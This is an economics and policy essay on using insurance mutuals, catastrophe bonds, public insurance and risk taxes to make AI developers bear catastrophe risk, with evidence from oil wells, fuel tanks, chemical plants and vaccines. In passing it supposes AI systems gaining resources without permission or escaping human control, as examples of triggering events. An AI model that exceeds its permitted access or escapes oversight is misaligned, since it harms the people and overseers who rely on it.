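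Trout proposes that developers form a mutual and insure one another. The mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers, an arrangement with precedents in the nuclear industry. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to form a joint pool, which would charge more. In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze uses shipowners' mutual clubs, which date from 1855, as a model for AI insurance.

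*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that a mutual insurer could discipline any of its members because no single member would control the board. That works against one reckless member, but if a mutual had only five members and all of them wanted weaker rules, there would be no other owners to object. A mutual with thousands of members would not have this weakness.

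Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by its industry's usual practice. Trout points out that a single insurer for the whole industry might then want to keep that standard low, since a higher one would make its customers liable more often. Strict liability removes this incentive.

### The case against, from cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) makes the main case against relying on insurers, citing cyber insurance as a precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked and reward customers who used them. The market grew, but in Schwarcz and Wolff's account it did little to improve security.

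Cyber insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most attacks. Attackers also changed their methods whenever defences improved. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires instead of testing their systems, and a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if the encryption was poor. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, which gave customers little reason to spend more on security.

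Competition made this worse. A second article by Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describes how brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep their checks light. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who kept investigation findings out of written records so that victims couldn't use them in court, which reduced customers' risk of lawsuits but not their risk of attacks.

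Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic controls to require, such as two-factor authentication. Insurers have also priced the total risk fairly well. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims.

But an insurer can be profitable even if its customers are not secure. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude prices can keep insurers solvent, and Trout accepts that they do not reward care. Trout still argues that a premium based on a developer's size makes growth more expensive, which could slow a race. That is true, but reckless developers would keep their cost advantage over careful ones.

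They also disagree about what caused the losses that led insurers to double or triple many premiums around 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute them to a rise in ransomware that insurers failed to predict. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. The pandemic probably made the losses worse, but it cannot explain the part of the increase that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019.

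Cyber insurance is good evidence about what would happen under the broad requirement that Trout opposes. It is weaker evidence about a mutual with five large members, because the mutual could test each member closely and would not have to compete for their business. But the mutual would still lack data on catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and safety tests now, and those rules would also help insurers.

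### Can insurers price a catastrophe they have never seen?

Nuclear insurance is the most encouraging precedent. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, a later study of actual accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer. Insurers' engineers also inspect each plant, and the surcharges they set agree fairly well with the regulator's safety reports.

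But this record comes from pricing damaged reactors, not public disasters. The Three Mile Island accident damaged a reactor core but cost insurers only about $71 million. Coverage limits also protected insurers from the largest losses, and the maximum cover they offer has barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

Terrorism insurance fared much worse. Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many insurers then stopped covering terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

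Life insurers had models of pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them.

Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they know they are covering it, even if they are unsure of the odds. This now partly applies to AI catastrophes, since insurers have heard of them, and scenario exercises like those of Carpenter and colleagues could extend it to more of them. But a mutual for AI developers would have no past AI catastrophes to study, unlike life insurers, which had centuries of epidemics.

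Insurers may be able to cover much larger AI losses than they do now. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that they could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on data, standards and monitoring. For the largest catastrophes, it suggests a mutual insurer, special liability rules, government support or catastrophe bonds.

### How a catastrophe bond would work

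A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster, so victims do not depend on the solvency of the company that caused it. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Daniel Reti published the main proposal for AI catastrophe bonds in AI Frontiers in January 2026. He has a commercial interest in the subject, as he heads a start-up that measures AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile.

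Suppose developers want $500 million of cover. They set up a separate company, which sells $500 million of bonds to investors and keeps the money in safe assets. The developers pay the investors 10 to 14 percent of that sum each year, or $50 million to $70 million. The investors get their $500 million back when the bonds expire, unless a catastrophe happens first. In that case, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose the amount released.

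The developers' payments would be five to seven times the average payout that Reti assumes. Investors would want compensation for the uncertainty about the risk and for losing their money at a bad time, since an AI catastrophe would probably bring down technology shares too. Reti suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

To reward safety, an independent index would rate each developer, and those with worse ratings would pay more. Reti expects groups that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, to supply much of the evidence. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar bond whose price would depend on an AI system's expected impact and on how predictably it behaves. Investors would set the final price in either design, but few could judge a frontier model themselves, so they would rely heavily on the ratings.

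The contract also has to define the catastrophe. Reti discusses three kinds of trigger.

- A court's award of damages would identify the right cases, but victims might wait years for the money.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow a quick payment. But the event might do little damage. Depending on the wording, the break-ins of 2026 could have cost investors their money.
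- Total losses from AI across the industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of a reckless one's accident.

A contract could combine the first two by setting the money aside after a measurable event and paying it out after a court ruling.

The choice of trigger also determines whether a bond can cover losses for which victims have no legal claim. In the hypothetical blackout, a bond triggered by a court award would pay nothing to the bookshop that lost two weeks of income, because the shop has no claim under negligence law. A bond that paid into a victims' fund once investigators confirmed that an AI model had helped cause the blackout could compensate the shop. Developers would have little reason to buy such a bond voluntarily, since it would cover harm for which they are not liable, so a government would have to require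 it.

Even then the cover would be small. Reti calculates that five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, and he hopes for $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Five billion dollars is 5 percent of the losses in the blackout. He adds that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers assume. Investors might also just distrust the trigger.

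### The government as insurer of last resort

A government might be able to pay for a $500 billion catastrophe, which neither a mutual nor a bond market could do. Trout's 2024 proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, starts from the observation that governments cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help. They therefore already insure part of the risk from AI without charging developers.

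Under Trout's programme, developers would have to pay a fee for every large training run, and the government would cover disasters too big for private insurers. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would provide the probabilities. If the survey implied that a new model would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $500 billion loss, a fair fee would be $500 million for each year of the model's use.

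Developers would like the survey to produce low numbers. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If respondents predict that 10 percent of them will answer "1 in 1,000" but 20 percent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is 1 in 1,000 will therefore expect others to underestimate how many people share that belief.

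Trout would also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger, because that would raise its rivals' fees. Most respondents would therefore need to be independent. A more basic problem is that the survey can only reveal what experts honestly believe. If those beliefs differ by a factor of a hundred, the fee will depend on who takes part.

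A public insurer has an advantage over private ones because it can borrow after a disaster instead of setting the whole sum aside in advance. It therefore doesn't need to charge developers several times the expected loss. But it may charge too little for political reasons. Trout notes that the American government provided terrorism cover at subsidised rates after the 2001 attacks.

The fee cannot work as insurance against existential risk because, as Trout observes, governments are also judgment-proof if humanity does not survive. It can still work as a Pigouvian charge by making a developer take the risk into account. If a training run raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, and the government counted only American lives, valued at $10 million each, the fee would be $3.4 billion. A developer might then cancel the run or find a safer way to do it.

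Saving the money for a future payout would be pointless in that case, so Trout wants to spend it on safety research. The government would add to developers' own contributions under a formula that favours projects with many supporters. It takes the square root of each contribution, adds the results and squares the total. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million

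with $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula pays most for research that several rivals need and none would fund alone, though developers could abuse it by agreeing to support one another's projects.

### What should a tax be levied on?

A government could also tax AI risk without promising to insure anyone. Faivre and Cen argue that this has practical advantages. Tax authorities already know how to audit companies, and Congress can pass many tax measures with a simple majority in the Senate, while most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Their reasons for taxing AI are to discourage harm, to share out costs and gains, and to pay for oversight, but only the first requires a tax that rises with risk.

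The taxes now under discussion mostly serve the other two purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Neither tax would fall if a developer made its models safer.

Computing power seems a natural basis for a risk tax because it is easier to measure than danger and larger models tend to be more capable. But safety research uses computing power too, so the tax would make that research more expensive unless the law exempted it, and an exemption would give developers a reason to label other work as safety research. Developers could also move their training abroad, as Faivre and Cen warn companies may do to avoid a tax on electricity.

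Revenue is simpler to audit. A tax on domestic sales would also cover foreign developers, wherever they trained their models. But revenue is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A developer that gave away a dangerous model would pay nothing, and so would one that used such a model only inside the company. A careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one with the same sales.

Only a tax on assessed risk would reward B for its extra safety work, and the assessment would not have to be very accurate. B spends $0.5 billion a year to prevent $1.6 billion of expected harm. If assessors detected only 40 percent of the difference between the two companies, A would pay $640 million more in tax than B, which is more than B spends on the extra safety work. But the assessors would have to rank the companies correctly, and if they mistook good paperwork for safety, the tax could reward the wrong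 company.

A reasonable compromise would be to charge every developer above a certain level of capability and give large discounts to those that passed independent tests. The basic rate would still be a guess, and the discounts would need regular revision as models changed. Faivre and Cen see taxes as an addition to other AI rules, and this design depends on those rules because the discounts require tests and audits to be in place first.

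### How much of each gap would remain?

The next table applies these instruments to the worked estimate's developer, which has $150 billion and is liable in half of all catastrophes. It assumes the instruments do not change the chance of a catastrophe. The gaps are in millions of dollars a year.

| Instrument | Who sets the price | Main evidence | Legal gap | Asset gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | None | 800 | 667.5 |
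| Mutual with $2 billion of cover | The mutual | Tests and inspections | 800 | 666.4 |
| $500 million bond, court trigger | Investors | Safety ratings | 800 | 667.2 |
| $500 million bond, measured trigger | Investors | Safety ratings | 797.2 | 667.2 |
| Public insurer, for damages owed | Government agency | Survey of experts | 800 | 0 |
| Public insurer, for all losses | Government agency | Survey of experts | 0 | 0 |
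| Tax on assessed risk | Government | Tests and audits | 800, but taxed | 667.5, but taxed |

The private instruments barely change either gap. The bond with a measured trigger would pay out in any of the three catastrophes. Their combined yearly chance is 1.11 percent, so the bond's expected payout is about $5.6 million a year. Half of that would go to victims whom the developer did not legally owe, which would reduce the legal gap by about $2.8 million. For a developer this rich, the case for a mutual depends almost entirely on whether it would prevent catastrophes. If its inspections made all three catastrophes 10 percent less likely, they would reduce the subsidy by $147 million a year, over 100 times as much as its cover would. Private cover matters more for the victims of a start-up, which might otherwise pay them almost nothing.

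Liability insurance cannot close the legal gap, because it pays only what the customer owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on frontier AI, whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. A public insurer that covered only damages owed would be limited in the same way. Trout therefore combines the public programme with strict liability, which would make companies liable for the harm in the legal gap, so that the programme could pay for it. The zeros in the table also depend on the government being able to find $10 trillion after the largest catastrophe.

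A tax, by contrast, charges the developer without compensating anyone. If the rate were right, the developer would no longer receive a subsidy, but victims would still depend on Congress for help. The right amount would be $1.47 billion a year, which is the full expected loss of $1.6 billion minus the $132.5 million the developer already expects to pay in damages. A government that combined a tax with compulsory insurance would also have to deduct the expected losses the insurance covers, or the developer would pay twice for the same risk.

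## What happened when other industries had to cover their accident risk?

No government yet charges AI developers for catastrophic risk, so predictions of how developers would respond have to rely on evidence from other industries. Economists have studied oil drillers, filling stations and chemical plants before and after a change in who paid for their accidents. Companies generally took more care when more of their own money was at stake, but some shifted the risk to companies that had no money to pay for accidents.

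### Texas makes its oil drillers post bonds

When an oil well stops producing, its owner has to seal it because an unsealed well may leak methane and pollute groundwater. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). A small driller could avoid that cost by going bankrupt and leaving the state with an "orphan" well.

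In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, usually by paying an insurer to guarantee its clean-up costs. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare companies that already had bonds with similar companies that did not need them yet.

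About 15 percent of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 9 percent the year before, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. The exit rate was 28 percent among the smallest fifth of companies and stayed at 7 percent among the largest fifth. All but the largest fifth cut their output by about 5 percent on average once they had bonds. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of that production.

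Accidents fell much more than output did. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 3 wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers accounted for the improvement, while large ones hardly changed. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69 percent per active rig, or by 51 percent after subtracting the change in neighbouring Louisiana. The blowout figure is the weakest of these results because Boomhower had only statewide totals, which don't show how much of the fall came from the companies that the rule affected.

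The bonds did not stop companies from abandoning wells. The Texas Railroad Commission's *2025 Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025) counts 10,029 orphan wells in August 2025, and Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) puts the number above 12,000 by April 2026. One likely reason is that the bonds were small. A company with ten wells could post $25,000, although sealing all ten would cost at least $200,000. Bonds this size pushed out many of the worst drillers, but an owner in trouble could still save money by abandoning its wells.

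### Michigan changes the price of insurance

The Texas rule made companies buy cover that many had lacked. Michigan's owners of underground fuel tanks already had cover, but the state changed how they paid for it.

Federal rules from the late 1980s required owners of fuel tanks, mostly filling stations, to have $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund that provided this cover for a flat fee, typically about $100 a tank, and paid most of the cost from fuel taxes. The fee was flat, so an owner with a rusting steel tank paid the same as one with a new fibreglass tank. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to save its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

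Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One insurer's annual premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after the change.

| Leaks per 100 sites per year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
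| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Sites closed at almost the same rate in both states, so the number of closures doesn't explain Michigan's larger drop. Station owners in Michigan either maintained their tanks better or closed the leakiest ones first.

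The $400 million is probably too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had further to fall. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.51. Against that baseline, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks and saved about $250 million. Only one state made the switch, so something else in Michigan could explain part of the difference. Still, the amount of cover hardly changed, which makes the study the best evidence that the way insurers set a premium affects safety.

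### When companies became less liable

Two studies examine the opposite change. The 1998 Supreme Court ruling that could protect SpaceX from claims over xAI's models overturned a broader rule of parent-company liability that courts in some regions had applied. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares chemical releases at plants in those regions with releases at plants where parents already had the stronger protection, allowing for differences between parent companies and between chemicals.

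Over the next five years, the newly protected companies' plants put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground. They also cut their efforts to make production cleaner by 15 to 17 percent, while output and employment did not measurably change. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

Bellon's *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* found a similar response to a 1996 law that reduced lenders' liability for pollution on borrowers' property. Borrowers polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7 percent. Lenders can evidently make a borrower more careful if they expect to share the liability, which lends some support to making an AI developer's investors or parent company liable.

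### Passing the danger to someone with no money

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the company's plant floor, and fumes sometimes stopped nearby traffic. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the company $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 and never paid (Alberini and Austin, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, 1999).

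It is harder to establish how common such arrangements are. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied how small companies entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for slow-developing diseases was growing. They link this growth in liability to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky industries, and suggest that large companies were splitting off their hazardous work. But small companies might also have entered on their own, because the prospect of bankruptcy lowered their costs. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number.

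Oil shipping offers mixed evidence on whether companies reorganize to avoid liability. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that companies owning a single ship had 29.6 percent of the tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. If one of these tankers spills its oil, victims can't reach ships that the same owner holds through other companies. Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on spill liability only in 1990, so these figures don't show how much of the rise the new law caused. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (2002) finds that the major oil companies came to rely less on outside shippers, contrary to what many people had expected.

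*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026), the newest study, covers hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. It found that owners often sell low-revenue wells, especially to companies with lower revenues. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be properly sealed than idle wells that had not been sold. Some of these sales are probably efficient, since small companies can have lower running costs, and NBER notes that wells sold to them are more likely to stay in production. But a seller also gains if the buyer will never pay for the clean-up.

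### When liability drove out vaccines and insurers

Making companies pay for harm can also drive products that people need off the market. In the early 1980s American parents began suing the makers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, over brain damage they blamed on it. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine, and in late 1984 health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses. The remaining company, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of DTP. By 1986 it charged $11.40 a dose, including $8 for liability. Later research mostly failed to support claims of permanent brain damage, so the price reflected the risk of lawsuits more than the risk of the vaccine.

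Congress replaced most of these lawsuits with a public fund, which has compensated injured children since 1988 without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. The tax at first varied with the expected cost of injuries, at $4.56 for DTP and 29 cents for polio vaccine, a rare example of a risk-based charge. In 1997 Congress changed it to 75 cents for each disease that a vaccine prevents. A predictable tax kept manufacturers in the market, but it no longer rewards them for making safer vaccines.

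Insurers have also left markets. By 1983 at least a dozen American companies sold pollution insurance, and more than 40 shared the risk through a pool. By the end of 1984, according to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, about eight remained worldwide, and only two of them covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. Michigan and its neighbours set up their public tank funds partly in response to this shortage. If a government made AI developers buy insurance and insurers then withdrew, it could face the same choice of whether to set up a public fund. A fund that charged every developer a flat fee would remove the reward for care that the policy was meant to create.

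### What AI developers might do

The next table uses these findings to predict the effects of a charge that rises with a developer's risk. Direct evidence from other industries supports the first two predictions. The others rely on looser comparisons or on theory.

| Decision | Likely effect of the charge | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | More, especially at developers with little to lose | Evidence from Texas, Michigan and chemical plants |
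| Entry by small developers | Fewer start-ups working on the riskiest models | Evidence from Texas |
| Prices to customers | A small rise if the charge matches the risk | Arithmetic, with vaccines as a warning |
| Publishing model weights | Less if the original developer keeps paying, more if it doesn't | Analogy with sales of old wells |
| Moving abroad | Some training moves, but fewer sales do | Analogy with oil tankers |
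| Pace of release | Slower if the risk is large enough | Theory |

Large drillers in Texas changed little because they could already pay for their accidents. Anthropic and Google could similarly pay for a $10 billion accident, so compulsory cover of that size would mainly affect start-ups. A $10 trillion catastrophe would put every developer in the position of the small drillers, which could not pay for the damage they might cause.

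Losing small companies would also do more harm in AI than in drilling. Texas still had thousands of drillers after its rule took effect, whereas the loss of one or two frontier developers could noticeably weaken competition. Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that liability always favours large companies if a company twice the size of another, with the same safety spending per unit of output, has no more accidents in total. AI may come close to meeting this condition because one set of safeguards protects every copy of a model, although a developer with more users also has more attackers among them.

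For published weights, the most important detail is who pays the charge after publication. If whoever runs a model had to pay, a developer could publish a dangerous one and leave thousands of small companies responsible for the charge, much as an oil company can pass on the cleanup costs of an old well by selling it. If the developer remained responsible, publishing would become more expensive than running the model on its own servers, because nobody can recall published copies.

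Wells and filling stations can't leave the country, so those studies contain no evidence about relocation. Tankers can leave, and in 1990 Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. An AI developer could train its models abroad, but it would probably still want American customers, so a charge on American sales would apply to it.

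### Why AI may respond differently

Michigan had more than 1,600 tank leaks a year before its reform, and cleaning one up cost about $125,000 on average. With so many leaks, insurers could learn which tanks leaked, and economists could later check whether the premiums had worked. Catastrophes are too rare for either. Suppose five AI developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing one, and a charge halves that chance. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in 20 years would be 37 percent without the charge and 61 percent with it, so even 20 years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the charge had worked.

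Regulators would have to judge the risk of an AI catastrophe by smaller incidents and safety tests, as economists used rule violations in Texas. Developers might then reduce the incidents that regulators count without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. An AI developer can also keep a dangerous test result to itself more easily than a tank owner could keep hiding a leak. Inspectors tested the soil when an owner removed a tank, and failing to report a suspected leak could cost $11,000 a day.

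Tank owners also knew what they could buy to reduce their risk. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a basic one and saved over $5,300 in premiums during its life. No comparable product exists for an AI model that might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Where developers don't know how to make a model safe, a charge can still reduce the risk by leading them to delay or cancel its release, but the studies of tanks and wells contain little evidence on how strongly developers would respond.

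### When a charge would delay a release

Suppose a developer could release a model now, with an expected loss to other people of $8 billion, or spend another three months on safety work that halves this loss. The delay would cost it $3 billion in profit and prevent $4 billion of expected harm. If the developer pays a share c of the expected loss, waiting is worthwhile when

c × $4 billion ≥ $3 billion

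so it waits only if it pays for at least three-quarters of the loss. The developer in the worked estimate expected to pay 8 percent. At that rate the delay would save it $320 million, and it would release the model immediately.

A charge could work at a lower rate if every developer faced it. Part of the $3 billion is business the developer would lose to rivals while it waited. If the rivals faced the same charge and also waited, the delay might cost each developer only $1 billion, and a charge for a quarter of the loss would be enough.

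The result also depends on the size of the risk. If the expected loss were $1.6 billion, as in one year of the worked estimate, a delay that halved it would save $0.8 billion. A developer charged for the full loss would still not give up $3 billion in profit to wait, and the delay would cost more than the harm it prevented. If the $10 trillion catastrophe were ten times as likely, the expected loss would be $10.6 billion, and charging for 57 percent of it would be enough to make the developer wait.
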